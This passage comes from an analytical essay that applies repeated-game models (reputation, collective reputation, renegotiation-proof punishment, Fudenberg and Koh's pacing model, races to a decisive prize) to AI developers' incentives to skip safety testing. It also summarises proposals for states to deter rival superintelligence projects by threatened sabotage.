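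A small doubt about a patient firm's type therefore rules out the equilibrium in which nobody ever trusts the firm, which the folk theorems can't rule out. The doubt can also sustain careful conduct when everyone knows which round is the last, even though the premium model would unravel in that case.

The argument holds only if customers can see the firm's conduct even when they don't rely on it. If they refuse to buy, they learn nothing, and a careful newcomer may never get the chance to prove itself. The argument is also strongest when each customer deals with the firm only briefly. A regulator or a very large client also considers its own future, and Mailath and Samuelson report much weaker results for such long-lived partners. Such a partner may expect good conduct and still not respond to it, for fear of what the firm would do later.

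### Why such reputations wear away

In Fudenberg and Levine's model, customers can see everything the firm has done. In *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003) considered customers who see only noisy results, such as a product that sometimes fails even when the firm was careful. They proved that a firm can't permanently keep a reputation for conduct that would not be an equilibrium in a single round. If it is an ordinary firm, customers eventually become almost certain that it is.

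The reputation fails because customers come to trust the firm so much that a product failure barely changes their minds. Suppose a product fails in 10 per cent of rounds if the firm tests and in 30 per cent if it doesn't. A customer who is 50 per cent sure that the firm is the committed type, and expects an ordinary firm to skip its tests, drops to 25 per cent after one failure. A customer who is 99 per cent sure drops only to 97. Once customers are that confident, skipping a test does little damage to an ordinary firm's reputation, so it starts to skip occasionally. Customers can't identify it as ordinary from a single failure, but they can from the extra failures over a long enough record.

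The two theorems are consistent because Fudenberg and Levine's result concerns the firm's payoff as calculated at the start. A patient firm can enjoy many good rounds before its reputation fades, and it discounts what happens afterwards. Those good rounds don't compensate the people who use its products later, who in AI development might also be using more capable models.

Better monitoring can prevent the decay. If customers saw the firm's conduct exactly, one lapse would expose it, and a reputation could last forever. Constantly renewed doubt about the firm can also help. Mailath and Samuelson describe models in which a firm may change without its customers noticing, perhaps because a key employee has left. Even an excellent record then leaves customers unsure, so the firm has to keep proving itself, which it will do if the cost of high effort is low enough.

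The kind of news that reaches customers also affects when a firm takes care. In a model by Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn that the survey covers, customers sometimes learn of a breakdown that only a low-quality product could have had. A firm may invest to protect a good reputation but stop once a breakdown has ruined it, because customers expect no further investment and so won't raise their opinion of the firm. If customers hear only about breakthroughs, a firm may instead stop investing while its reputation is good. News about safety is mostly news of failures, so reputation may do little to restrain a developer whose reputation is already ruined.

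### When outsiders judge the whole industry

Reputation works this way only if outsiders can tell one firm from another. When they can't, one firm's poor quality reduces future sales for every firm in the industry, as Klein and Leffler observed.

Suppose five developers each earn a premium of 10 a round, and the premium depends on the group's average conduct. If one of them skips its tests, everyone's premium falls by a fifth in every later round. With a discount factor δ of 0.9, this costs each firm 18. A developer that saves 50 by skipping therefore gains 32 overall, while the other four lose 72 between them. If customers had instead withdrawn the whole premium from only the firm that skipped, that firm would have lost 90, so it would have run the tests.

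The other four therefore have a reason to police the fifth, though each would rather the others paid. If inspections cost 30, no single firm would pay for them to avoid a loss of 18, but the four would gain by splitting the cost.

Tirole (1993), in *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, analysed how a group's reputation interacts with its members' own records. Outsiders rely on the group's average past conduct because they see each member's record only imperfectly. The group's reputation would be irrelevant if they saw each record perfectly, but no member would have a reason to protect it if nobody could see any part of those records. Tirole gives the example of car workers, whose names buyers never learn but who take care because the manufacturer can see who did poor work and fire them.

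An industry body could do the same job for firms, as the chemical and nuclear industries have tried. For this to work, the body would have to see more of what firms do than customers can, and expulsion would have to harm the expelled firm.

Tirole's main application is corruption, and it shows how a group can get stuck with a bad reputation. In the model, a temporary rise in temptation leads many people to cheat. Once they have a record of cheating, they have less to gain from honesty, so they continue. Newcomers fall under the same suspicion because outsiders can't tell them from older members. They would gain too little from honesty for too long, so they cheat as well, and the suspicion persists after the people who caused it have left. A brief crackdown doesn't reverse the process, though Tirole presents this asymmetry as an example, not a general law. If AI development works in a similar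 way, one period of corner-cutting could leave even new developers with little to gain from being careful.

### Harm to bystanders and care that nobody sees

The condition c ≤ dδm/(1 − δ) has no term for the harm from an accident. A firm that can save 20 when its limit is 18 will skip the test whether the likely damage to strangers is trivial or enormous. Severe harm may be easier to notice, which raises d, and it may upset customers who weren't hurt themselves. Regulators can also act for people who have no business to withdraw. Otherwise, reputation protects bystanders only as a side effect of protecting the people whose money or labour the firm needs.

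Reputation can reward quality even when buyers judge it imperfectly after using a product. In *Reputation and Product Quality*, Rogerson (1983) found that better firms still end up with more customers in this case, because fewer leave dissatisfied. But this depends on customers encountering poor quality often enough that some of them leave, and skipping a test for a rare fault seldom has that effect.

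A developer that can fund either a polished safety report or a long search for rare faults, but not both, has a commercial reason to choose the report. Klein and Leffler argue that conspicuous spending on a brand can reassure buyers by showing how much the firm has to lose. But the firm loses the brand's value only if buyers find out that it cheated, so this spending doesn't solve the problem.

Concern for its reputation can even make a firm behave worse. Mailath and Samuelson recount a model by Ely and Välimäki in which a doctor and a patient both want the right treatment, but patients suspect that some doctors prescribe the drastic treatment to everyone. A good doctor who has had to prescribe it several times in a row is then tempted to withhold it from the next patient who needs it, to avoid looking like one of them. Patients foresee this and stay away. A developer that searches hard for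 dangerous faults and publishes what it finds could face a similar problem if customers take a long list of faults as a sign of carelessness. It could protect its reputation by publishing less or searching less hard.

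## Punishing a corner-cutter when retaliation means racing faster

A rival that retaliates against a careless developer by skipping its own tests puts people in danger, whereas a customer who leaves that developer does not. If one unsafe model could end the business of every firm in the industry, the rival also raises its own risk of going out of business by retaliating. A developer thinking of cutting corners may therefore doubt that its rival would retaliate.

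To see this in the testing example, suppose each firm also earns 10 points a round from products it already sells, so the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 become 15, 13, 11 and 10. The discount factor δ is 0.9, and each firm that skips its tests adds the same small chance per round of an accident that ends both businesses.

If B skips in every round, A gains 1 point a round by skipping too. When each skipping firm adds a 1 per cent chance of an accident, A's future is worth about 93 points even if both firms skip, and A loses an expected 0.84 points from the extra risk to that future. This is less than A gains, so its threat to retaliate is credible. When each skipping firm adds 1.5 per cent, the expected loss is 1.17 points, which is more than A gains, so A would rather keep testing alone.

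B's own fear of an accident may not restrain it either. Against a careful rival, B gains 2 points by skipping tests and risks a future worth 130. If the accident risk is 1.5 per cent, the expected loss is about 1.8 points, so B still skips. Between about 1.2 and 1.7 per cent, the risk deters A from retaliating but doesn't deter B from cheating, so B can skip tests for ever while A keeps testing.

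### Short punishments with a way back

Deterrence often does not require permanent retaliation. In the original testing example, with δ at 0.9, two rounds of mutual skipping reduce a cheat's payoff by 3.4 points, more than the 2 points gained by cheating. If each skipping firm adds a 1 per cent chance of disaster per round, two rounds create a risk of about 4 per cent, whereas permanent skipping makes a disaster certain eventually.

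*On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting* (Abreu, 1988) shows that such punishments can be simple. Players can sustain any subgame-perfect equilibrium outcome with one normal path of play and one punishment path for each player. A player faces the same punishment whatever the offence, and the punishment restarts if the player resists it.

Abreu's earlier *Extremal Equilibria of Oligopolistic Supergames* applied the idea to firms in a cartel and derived a stick-and-carrot punishment, in which all the firms go through a harsh period after any cheating and then return to cooperation. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Application*, a course chapter on implicit cartels, explains why firms would carry out a punishment that costs them money too. Refusing to take part prolongs the punishment and delays the return to high profits.

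Suppose the two developers can fight a one-round price war in which each loses 2 points, while a developer that sits out gets 0. With a δ of 0.4, lasting restraint is worth 5 points, and a price war followed by restraint is worth −2 + 0.4 × 5, or 0. A developer that skips its tests gets 5 points and then faces a future worth 0, so it does no better than it would with lasting restraint. A developer that sits out the war gets 0 and faces the same war in the next round, so it gains nothing by sitting out. Grim trigger would need a δ of at least 0.5.

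When developers punish a corner-cutter by racing faster, they build more capable models that may stay dangerous after they slow down, whereas a price war has few lasting effects once prices recover. Developers would therefore do better to use a punishment that costs money, such as a price cut, than to skip tests.

### Talking one's way out of a punishment

Subgame perfection requires only that neither firm would gain by abandoning the punishment alone. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, objected that both firms might abandon it together. After cheating, B can point out that years of both firms skipping tests would hurt A as much as B, and propose that they resume testing. If A agrees, the punishment never happens, and if B expects A to agree, the threat of punishment won't deter it from cheating.

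*Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, a set of lecture notes by Ray (2006), illustrates the paradox with a two-round game. The players could earn 4 each in the first round if they agreed to reward good conduct with a second-round outcome worth 3 each and punish bad conduct with one worth 1 each. But if they can talk again before the second round, they will choose the outcome worth 3 whatever happened in the first. Without the threat of the worse outcome, they can no longer earn 4 each in the first round.

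*Collective dynamic consistency in repeated games* (Bernheim and Ray, 1989) proposed a minimum requirement for an agreement to survive renegotiation, and Farrell and Maskin independently proposed the same one. The agreement may not, at any stage, prescribe a future that both players like less than a future it prescribes at some other stage. Grim trigger fails this requirement because both players would rather return to cooperation than stay in the punishment.

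Restraint can still survive if the punishment benefits the victim. In Farrell and Maskin's solution for the prisoner's dilemma, the cheat cooperates for a while as the victim defects, and then both return to cooperating. In the testing example, B would test alone for one round while A skipped. With δ at 0.9, A then expects 32 points instead of the 30 it would get by forgiving B at once, so it has no reason to renegotiate. B expects 27 points if it accepts the punishment and 25.3 if it refuses for a round and has to start again, so it accepts. Cheating and then accepting the punishment is worth 29.3 points, less than the 30 from testing throughout.

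The same penance works in the harder example at the start of this section, where a 1.5 per cent risk meant that A's threat to skip testing for ever was not credible. A is willing to skip testing for one round while B tests, because only one firm adds to the danger in that round. B gets 130 points from restraint, but only about 126 from cheating and then doing penance.

Renegotiation limits cooperation more in other games. Farrell and Maskin found that when two firms compete on price, an agreement to share the whole monopoly profit survives renegotiation only if each firm gets at least nearly a third of it. They also discuss a variant of stone-paper-scissors in which renegotiation rules out cooperation entirely, because no punishment hurts one player without hurting the other.

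Their argument assumes that the victim will believe a cheat who promises to behave. *Reneging and Renegotiation* instead assumes that other players will distrust the later promises of a player who cheated early on. In some games this allows much more cooperation, because a cheat can no longer win back cooperation with a promise. Distrust seems the more natural assumption for AI developers, at least until somebody can check the promise.

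### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh directly study retaliation by racing. At every moment, each of two firms chooses a development speed between 0 and 1. A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress, so it never falls. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, which is below 1. While the more capable firm is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms face a hazard (a chance per unit of time) of a disaster that permanently ends their profits. The less capable firm adds nothing to this hazard.

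A firm's profit at each moment is e^(αA − βB), where A is its own capability and B is its rival's. A unit of its own progress raises the logarithm of its profit by α, and a unit of its rival's progress lowers it by β. Since α is greater than β, both firms' profits rise when they progress equally.

Suppose α = 2, β = 1, g = 1/2, and the hazard is constant whenever the leader is ahead of safety. If both firms race, profits grow at α − β, or 1 per unit of time. If both pace themselves to safety, profits grow at half that rate, but the firms face no danger. Racing together therefore adds (1 − g)(α − β), or 0.5, to the growth rate, and it is worth the risk to the firms when the hazard is below 0.5.

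When the leader decides alone, its rival does not slow down in return. A leader that slows to the pace of safety therefore gives up (1 − g)α, or 1, in growth, so it slows only if the hazard is above 1.

| Hazard | Is it an equilibrium for both to race? | Can both pace permanently? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Yes | No |
| From 0.5 to 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Above 1 | No | Yes |

When the hazard rises with the distance from safety, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing from the safety threshold worth the same. The cutoffs then apply to the effective hazard.

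Below the lower cutoff, no threat can keep the firms pacing. A firm that races forever is sure to earn at least what it would if both raced, which is more than it would earn from pacing.

In the middle range both firms prefer pacing, but each needs to know that the other will pace too. Suppose the hazard is 0.9, the discount rate r is 3, and the leader is level with safety and 0.1 ahead of its rival. Racing is worth 0.345 to the leader, measured in multiples of its current profit rate. Slowing until the rival catches up is worth 0.370 if both then pace, but if the rival keeps racing it is worth 0.340, less than the leader would have got by racing.

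In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, the response to a breakaway resembles Farrell and Maskin's penance. The lagging firm develops at full speed until it catches up, while the leader waits, if it isn't too far past safety. Catching up adds no danger in the model, because danger depends only on the leader's capability. Grim trigger would also sustain pacing in the middle range, but it is open to renegotiation, because both firms would earn more by returning to pacing soon after a small breach than by racing for ever.

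Above the upper cutoff, the threat to race for ever is neither credible nor necessary. A firm that raced ahead of a careful rival would lose more from the hazard than it gained in growth, so each firm can stay careful whatever has happened before.

The threat stops being credible at exactly the hazard where the firms stop needing it. This result depends on the profit formula, in which progress raises a firm's profit by the same proportion whether its rival is racing or pacing. In the testing example, a firm gains more by skipping tests when its rival is careful than when its rival is careless, so there was a range of risks where neither the threat nor the fear of an accident was enough to prevent skipping. AI developers may be in either position. Being the only firm to release early could be worth much more than being one of two, which would make their situation more like the testing example.

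Faster progress in safety lowers both cutoffs. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because the firms then give up much less growth by pacing. Patience also favours pacing if the hazard rises during a race, since a patient firm gives more weight to the dangerous later stages.

Punishments meant to be short can become permanent in this model. Suppose the hazard is 0.9, and both firms race to punish a breach and then wait for safety to catch up. The wait takes as long as the race did, and the danger continues throughout. If the race lasts more than about 0.12 units of time, the firms get so far ahead of safety that both would rather race for ever than wait.

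Cooperation between firms doesn't always mean safety, either. Fudenberg and Koh show that, for some values in the middle range, sufficiently patient firms can both earn more by taking turns supporting each other's risky development than by pacing.

### What a hidden sprint leaves behind

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a new capability stays inside the firm for a time L before the firm deploys it. Until then the rival can't see it, and it creates neither profit nor danger. Once the rival sees a breach, the models it develops faster in response take a further L to reach the market.

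In the testing example, once a firm catches its rival cheating, both get 1 point a round. In this model, the cheat stays ahead even after it is caught, because it builds a lead of (1 − g)L during the hidden sprint and both firms then race at the same top speed. With the example's numbers and an L of 1, the cheat earns 65 per cent more for the rest of the race than it would if the two firms were level.

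The value of cheating, B(L), has one part for the period when the rival's products still reflect pacing and another for the race that follows:

B(L) = ∫₀ᴸ e^(−(r − α + βg + λ)s) ds + e^(β(1 − g)L) ∫_L^∞ e^(−(r − α + β + λ)s) ds,

where λ is the constant hazard. With the example's numbers this becomes

B(L) = 1/(1.5 + λ) − e^(−(1.5 + λ)L) × [1/(1.5 + λ) − 1/(2 + λ)].

Pacing is worth P(0) = 1/(r − g(α − β)) = 0.4. The longest lag at which the firms can sustain pacing is L*, where B(L*) = 0.4.

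| Hazard | Longest tolerable lag, L* |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

The unit of time is arbitrary, so the pattern matters more than the figures. At a hazard of 0.6, pacing is worth 0.4 and racing 0.385, so even a small head start makes cheating worthwhile. Firms facing a moderate danger therefore need to learn of each other's progress much sooner than firms facing a severe one. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that developers can gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for example through evaluators who work inside the company.

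These figures rest on the strong assumption that internal models are harmless and useless until release. A hidden sprint is more dangerous for the cheater than the figures imply if a model can cause a disaster inside the laboratory, and more rewarding if the model can help build its successor.

Better monitoring may not help immediately. An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), analyses firms that can stop development but never restart it. Once a firm stops, it adds no more danger and cannot retaliate by speeding up again. If there is a point at which a firm would stop even if its rival stood still, and each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race always ends by that point. If news of a stop travels too slowly, both firms may race until disaster, because a firm that stops first falls behind while its unaware rival keeps adding to the danger.

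Those results assume that each firm knows the other is rational. *Racing to Ruin* also covers firms that suspect their rival might never stop, in a setting where two rational firms would always prefer to stop together. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is moderate, stopping immediately and racing to disaster are both possible. Faster detection can then worsen outcomes before improving them, because each firm would like the other to stop first, and a firm loses less by waiting to see what its rival does if it finds out quickly.

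### How much depends on the assumptions

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* assumes that both firms know and agree on the hazard. Suppose instead that one developer puts the hazard at 0.9 and the other at 0.4. The sceptical developer values racing at 0.417 and pacing at 0.4, so it races, even though its rival threatens to race as well. Evidence about the danger could then do more to encourage restraint than any improvement in punishment.

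Even if the firms agree on the danger, they may differ in what they gain from progress, and Fudenberg and Koh's condition for grim trigger has to hold for each firm separately. If α is 2 for one firm and 3 for the other, with β still 1, their lower cutoffs are 0.5 and 1 respectively. At a hazard of 0.9, the firm with more to gain from its own progress will race. With a third firm, racing to punish one offender would also punish whoever had kept to the agreement.

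In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety advances at a speed g that neither firm controls, so the model leaves out the most literal kind of corner-cutting, moving staff and computing power from safety to speed. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026) models that choice. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed, and the danger rises. Above a certain market size, firms race even though reaching artificial general intelligence has a negative expected value for them. If firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model behaved this way, retaliation would lower g as well as raise capability, slowing the safety work that could later have let the rivals stop racing.

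The formula for profit also limits how far the numbers apply, because Fudenberg and Koh assume that r is greater than α − β. This means the profits of two racing firms must grow more slowly than the firms discount them. If those profits doubled every year, the firms would have to value a dollar next year at less than 50 cents today.

For people outside the two firms, the most important assumption is that a disaster ends both firms' profits. As in the reputation models, the firms ignore harm to bystanders unless it also hurts the firms themselves. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took harm to bystanders into account.

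### Penalties that fall on the cheat alone

A penalty that falls only on the cheat doesn't have to be enormous. In Fudenberg and Koh's model with a hazard of 0.9, a firm that races for ever against a rival that never speeds up earns 0.417, compared with 0.4 from pacing. Taking 4 per cent of its profits, starting on the day its faster models go on sale, would remove the gain. At a hazard of 0.6, the penalty would have to be 16 per cent. At 0.4, where the threat of a race is useless, a penalty of 24 per cent would still work.

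A penalty can start as soon as the breach is visible, whereas a rival that retaliates by racing has to build something first. But if the penalty starts a full unit of time late, it has to take 44 per cent of profits at a hazard of 0.9, and at a hazard of 0.6 even taking all profits would not be enough.

The people who impose the penalty must also be willing to do so, and some penalties have side effects on safety.

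| Penalty | Would the punisher carry it out? | Possible harm to safety |
|---|---|---|
| Customers move to a careful rival | Yes, if the rival's product is nearly as good | The cheat may cut its safety budget to save money |
| Staff resign | Some will, at a cost to themselves | The most careful people may leave first |
| A supplier withholds chips | Easily if other buyers are waiting, reluctantly if not | Little, unless the cheat can buy elsewhere |
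| A rival reports the breach to a regulator | Yes, since the rival gains from it | The rival may also make false reports |
| Partners exclude the cheat from shared research | Only if they can do without its contribution | High if the research is about safety |

When customers move from the cheat to a rival, or the rival reports a breach, the rival gains from the punishment and so has no reason to bargain it away. Farrell and Maskin's penance has the same advantage. A report to a regulator takes almost no effort, but it deters only if the regulator can check it and impose a penalty. Withholding chips slows the cheat directly, so it reduces the shared danger as well as the cheat's profits. But it needs the supplier's help, and a supplier may care more about the sale.

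Excluding a cheat from shared research needs the most care. Withholding computing power or commercial data slows the cheat down, but withholding ways to detect dangerous faults makes its models less safe, and its partners share the consequences.

A very heavy penalty can backfire by bringing a developer close to bankruptcy. The developer then has little future left to protect, so neither retaliation nor the fear of an accident restrains it much. Abreu's design avoids this by letting the offender return to cooperation. For example, a supplier could restore chip deliveries once inspectors had confirmed that the developer was testing again. A developer that refused inspection would wait longer for its chips.

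### Threatened sabotage between states

Governments can punish in ways that companies lawfully can't. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Each state would threaten to sabotage any rival project that seemed about to produce superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a range of escalating measures of this kind, from cyberattacks and model poisoning to the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains.

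The proposal is attractive when the alternative is to retaliate by racing faster because, as *Against racing to AGI* points out, mutual deterrence of this kind slows both sides down. But it replaces the danger of a faster race with the danger of an armed conflict.

Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that states would be tempted to sabotage one another anyway, because a rival with sole control of superintelligence could threaten their survival. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer several critics and explain how states could make this temptation less dangerous. States would agree on how to escalate step by step, allow inspections, and avoid protecting their projects against sabotage in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. They would mainly try to deter fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems design their successors with minimal human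 oversight.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND object that a state loses its project whether it gives the project up or a rival sabotages it. If the losses are about equal, the state may as well try, since the sabotage might fail. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the state would also have to pay for protecting its project, and would risk harsher measures if it persisted. This partly answers the objection, but it makes deterrence depend on the harm from escalation. Without that harm, sabotage may still stop a project, but the threat of it gives a state little reason not to start one.

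Sabotage also requires good information. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* notes that MAIM, unlike nuclear deterrence, doesn't rest on a threat to strike back after an attack. A state has to act before its rival succeeds, so it must know how close the rival is. A state that overestimates its rival's progress may attack a harmless project, and one that underestimates it may act too late. David Abecassis, another critic, argues that autonomous research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, which would leave no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time at months to years, and that states could agree on earlier warning points. They accept that poor visibility raises the risk of conflict, but argue that this is true of any race for superintelligence.

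Each side must also remain able to stop the other. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* says stability depends on both visibility and the capacity for sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other covert methods, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. A government that better secures its laboratories against theft may therefore also weaken deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves present MAIM as an arrangement to last some years, until states can move to one they can verify.

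## What changes when one round could decide everything

Retaliation, lost customers and withheld chips all come after the offence, so they deter a developer only if they will still be able to harm it by then. AI development may reach points after which they can't. A developer with a decisive lead can ignore a rival that starts racing, because the rival can no longer catch up, and it can ignore customers who have no better alternative. A catastrophe that ends the industry leaves no developer to punish. At such a point the developers are back in a one-shot game, one with a single round, where each does better by skipping tests whatever its rival does.

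### Adding a prize to the testing example

Suppose the two firms in the testing example are also competing for a prize worth V points, which only one of them can win. Their chances are equal when both test and when both skip, but a firm that skips alone raises its own chance by d in that round. It then gains T − R in ordinary profit plus dV. Under grim trigger it loses R − P in every later round, which is worth δ(R − P)/(1 − δ) today. Ignoring the small change in the chance of another round, restraint survives only if

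(T − R) + dV ≤ δ(R − P)/(1 − δ).

With δ at 0.9, the right-hand side is 18. Ordinary profit accounts for 2 of those points, leaving 16 for dV. If V is 1,000, restraint fails once d exceeds 1.6 percentage points. Without the prize, the same firms would have kept testing at any δ of one half or more. The omitted change favours cheating, since a firm that cheats and wins also escapes the punishment, but it amounts to only about 0.3 points here.

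A V of 1,000 is about 33 times what a firm can expect from testing in every round, so it represents something like lasting control of the whole field. Someone who expects the winner to have only a few very good years might put V at 100, and restraint would then hold as long as d stayed below 16 percentage points. Much of the disagreement about whether AI development is a one-shot contest is about the sizes of V and d, which nobody has measured.

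### When everyone knows which round is last

The unravelling from round 100 back to round 1 depends on a known last round, and there isn't one when each round has the same 10 per cent chance of being the last. A firm in round 100 expects nine more rounds on average, just as it did in round 1, so the threat of losing them remains as strong.

A decisive model that everyone could see coming would be worse than an ordinary last round, because the temptation to cut corners would be unusually large and there would still be no later round to restrain it. Developers would expect one another to skip the tests on that model, so they would have no future cooperation to lose by skipping them on the model before it.

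Economists have found two ways restraint can survive a known ending. David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson described one in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (1982). They assumed one player thinks there is a small chance that the other is committed to tit for tat, which means cooperating at first and then copying the rival's last move. They proved that the number of rounds in which either player defects then has an upper limit that doesn't depend on the length of the game, so in a long enough game the players cooperate most of the time.

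A simplified version shows why a small doubt is enough. Suppose A thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that B is committed to grim trigger, even in the last round, and otherwise expects B to skip every time. A can plan to test until the last round and skip only then, but switch to skipping for good if B skips first. Compared with skipping from the start, A gains 2 points in every round but the last if B is committed, and loses 1 point in total if B is not. If A is patient, this plan has the higher expected score when at least 51 rounds remain. An ordinary B that foresees this will want to seem committed, so it tests too.

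With only five rounds left, A would need to believe there was at least an 11 per cent chance that B was committed. A would also need to believe that B would keep the commitment with the prize in reach, which is hard when running a safety test means giving up 1,000 points. Doubts about a rival's type are therefore weak protection just before a decisive model.

In *Finitely Repeated Games* (1985), Jean-Pierre Benoit and Vijay Krishna showed that players can sustain cooperation in the earlier rounds even when everyone knows when the game will end. This can happen if the game played in each round has several equilibria and each player likes some better than others. The players can then agree to finish with a good equilibrium after good conduct and a bad one after bad conduct. A prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium, so its last round can't serve as a reward or a punishment.

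Suppose that two developers can join a scheme for sharing accident reports after their last release. Each gains 4 points if both join, and a firm that joins alone loses 1. Both joining and neither joining are equilibria, so the firms can agree beforehand that they will join only if both have tested their last models. With δ at 0.9, a developer that skips its last tests gains 2 points but loses 3.6, the discounted value of the scheme. Farrell and Maskin's objection to grim trigger applies here too, because once the last models are out, both firms gain by joining even if one skipped its tests. The arrangement also fails if one firm gains a decisive lead and no longer needs a partner.

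### Models of a race to a single finish

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models a one-round race. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI. It succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

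If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a small cut in safety of ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is better than losing by se, so the cut is worth εse/μ. It costs ε/n, because the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway and would now win with a more dangerous system. The two balance when

s = μ/(en),

or at full safety if μ is at least en. With two teams and both μ and e at 1, s is one half, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams it is 80 per cent. If the enmity falls to 0.5, the risk disappears for two teams and drops to 60 per cent for five. Rivals who would share the benefits of winning therefore have much less reason to cut corners, even with no later round in which to punish each other.

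In Armstrong and colleagues' model, knowing more about capabilities makes the teams less safe. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and μ at 2, the chance of disaster is zero if nobody knows any capabilities, 33 per cent if each team knows its own, and 42 per cent if each knows both. This is compatible with the earlier finding that good monitoring supports restraint, because the two results involve different kinds of information. In the model, a team learns how strong its rival is before choosing how safe to be, and it cuts safety if the rival is close. With monitoring in a repeated game, a firm learns what its rival did and can respond. A one-shot model excludes that response by design, so it can't show that developers have no way to respond.

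Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race*, add repeated interaction to the race. Teams earn a small benefit at each step, and the first to finish all the steps takes a large prize. In the main example, an unsafe team moves 1.5 times as fast as a safe one and avoids the cost of safety, but risks a disaster that wipes out its winnings. A team can be always safe, always unsafe or conditionally safe (playing tit for tat). Teams tend to copy whichever strategy has been earning more, rather than calculate ahead.

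When the race is only 100 steps long, the prize matters far more than the benefits along the way. Once the risk of disaster passes 33 per cent, all the teams would do better if everyone were safe, but the safe strategies prevail only above 78 per cent. At a risk of 75 per cent, teams followed the always-unsafe strategy 81 per cent of the time in the long run. Conditional safety did not help, because a team that is safe for a single step falls half a step behind an unsafe rival. Both then move at the same speed, so the rival wins the whole prize by that half step. Han and colleagues concluded that reciprocity is "irrelevant" when supremacy is near, but an efficient solution in itself when supremacy is distant.

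The conclusion about distant supremacy is weaker than it sounds. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), a revision of that draft, gives payoffs from which we can work out the role of retaliation. In a race of a million steps, with a 60 per cent risk of disaster and a 10 per cent chance per step that others discover unsafe work, a safe team earns about 1.0 point a step against a safe rival, while an unsafe team earns 0.87. Against an unsafe rival, the figures are 0.84 and 0.80. A team does better by working safely whatever its rival does, so fear of disaster is enough to deter unsafe work without retaliation.

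Retaliation makes a difference at lower risks. Imitation favours conditionally safe teams over unsafe ones from a risk of about 25 per cent, but favours always-safe teams only from about 56 per cent. However, the payoff formula leaves out the risk of disaster for a conditionally safe team once it has turned unsafe itself. If the team bore that risk as other unsafe teams do, the lower figure would rise to about 50 per cent and reciprocity would matter only in a narrow range of risks. A distant prize clearly reduces the temptation to cut corners, but the model gives much less support to the idea that reciprocity prevents the corner-cutting that remains.

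The revision is also more cautious about regulation. When supremacy is distant and the risk fairly low, it recommends encouraging risk-taking, because the teams would earn more on average. That average covers only the teams in the race. Adding teams widens the range of conditions in which unsafe conduct prevails even though everyone would do better with safety, because one unsafe team is enough to win.

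Even when a race has a single prize, the rivals' relative positions affect how dangerous it is. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that gradually learn about a risky technology and decide in each period whether to deploy it or wait. A win or a disaster ends the game. Losing is worse when enmity is high, but a disaster is always worse than losing. A state that is far behind, with little chance of winning, holds back, but a hostile and fairly capable laggard gambles on technology it doesn't yet understand. The danger then falls if the laggard catches up, because it can compete with a version it understands better.

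Safer technology can also raise the total risk in this model. In an example with fairly low enmity, both states always deploy the most powerful version they can build if each attempt carries less than about a 17 per cent risk of disaster. When the risk is slightly higher, the laggard waits, so a small improvement in safety can lead it to deploy as well.

In Stafford and colleagues' model, each state can respond only to current levels of knowledge, not to its rival's past conduct. This simplification is common in models of arms races, but it rules out grim trigger and every other punishment. Their results, like those of Armstrong and colleagues, describe how rivals behave without a shadow of the future. Neither model can show whether a decisive prize would outweigh a threat of retaliation.

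### Many releases, and nobody knows which one decides

The most obvious reply to the one-shot argument is that developers release models repeatedly, and no single release has to be decisive. Han and colleagues concede that a goal such as artificial general intelligence probably requires solving many separate problems, each with its own race, while their model includes only one race. Between releases, rivals can catch up and customers can leave.

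Even if one release will be decisive, the firms may not know which. Suppose skipping the tests on the decisive release would raise a firm's chance of winning by 50 percentage points. With V at 1,000, that is worth 500 points. If the firms can recognise the decisive release, a later punishment worth 18 points won't stop them from skipping its tests. But if each release has only a 1 in 50 chance of being decisive, skipping gains an expected 10 points plus the ordinary 2. That is less than 18, so the firms keep testing. They start skipping tests only when the chance per release rises above about 1 in 31.

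The protection depends on a developer not knowing that its next model is the important one, much as Rotemberg and Saloner's firms would find it easier to keep prices up if they couldn't see a boom coming. A developer that wrongly thinks it is in the last round will behave as if it were. Han and colleagues warn that advertising the imminent arrival of artificial general intelligence could speed up the race and reduce safety precautions.

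### When the winner shares the disaster

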